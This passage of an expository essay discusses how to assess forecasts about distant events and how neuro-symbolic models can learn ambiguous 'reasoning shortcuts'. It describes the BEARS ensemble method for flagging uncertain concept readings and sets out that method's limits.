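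That hope is hardest to test for questions that resolve decades ahead. Nobody can score a forecast about 2060 before 2060, and a model that is good at predicting next month may be bad at predicting decades ahead. Researchers could in principle train a model only on text from before 1990 and ask it about the present, but that would test only one 36-year period, in which many of the events depend on one another. They would also have to keep every later document out of the training data.

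Earlier events can help a little. Suppose A is an event in 2060 and B is a step towards it that may happen by 2035. In 2035, we can score the forecast for B. If B happened, a consistent forecaster must then give A the probability it previously gave to A given B. But the outcome of B doesn't show whether that conditional probability, the most important number here, was accurate.

### Measuring the freedom that remains

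When no anchor is available, a model's output can at least show how much the constraints leave undetermined. For small problems, a program can list every answer that satisfies the constraints and compare them. In MNIST-Half, the task with four sums, the three readings that fit the data agree only on 0 and 1. A system that weighted them equally would assign full probability to one reading for each of those two digits, assign one third to each possible reading of a 2, and still get every sum right.

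For larger problems, nobody can list all the readings. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approximation. It trains several networks on the same rules and correct conclusions, rewards each new network for reading the images differently from the earlier ones, and averages their readings. The networks agree and the average is confident when the rules force a single reading, but when the rules allow several, the networks can settle on different ones, which lowers confidence. The method made the networks' confidence in their readings more realistic without making their conclusions much less accurate.

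The images on which the networks disagree show people where a label would help, but not which reading is right. Marconato and colleagues write in their overview that preventing shortcuts effectively without a large labelling cost is an open problem, which makes knowing where a few labels should go more useful.

BEARS requires several training runs instead of one. More seriously, it can only average the readings that training finds. Disagreement between the networks proves that the constraints allow more than one reading, but the networks can agree even when several are allowed. If a wrong reading is much easier to learn than the others, every network may learn it despite the reward for being different, and the average will give high confidence to a wrong answer.

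For some questions, the answer that constraints alone support is not very useful. If we know only that a forecaster's probabilities for unrelated events are coherent, then replacing each probability p with 1 − p gives an equally acceptable forecast, and the two average to 50% for every event. Someone who wants a better answer about 2060 needs other evidence, such as how often similar changes have happened before, and has to accept that nobody can yet check whether the comparison is good.
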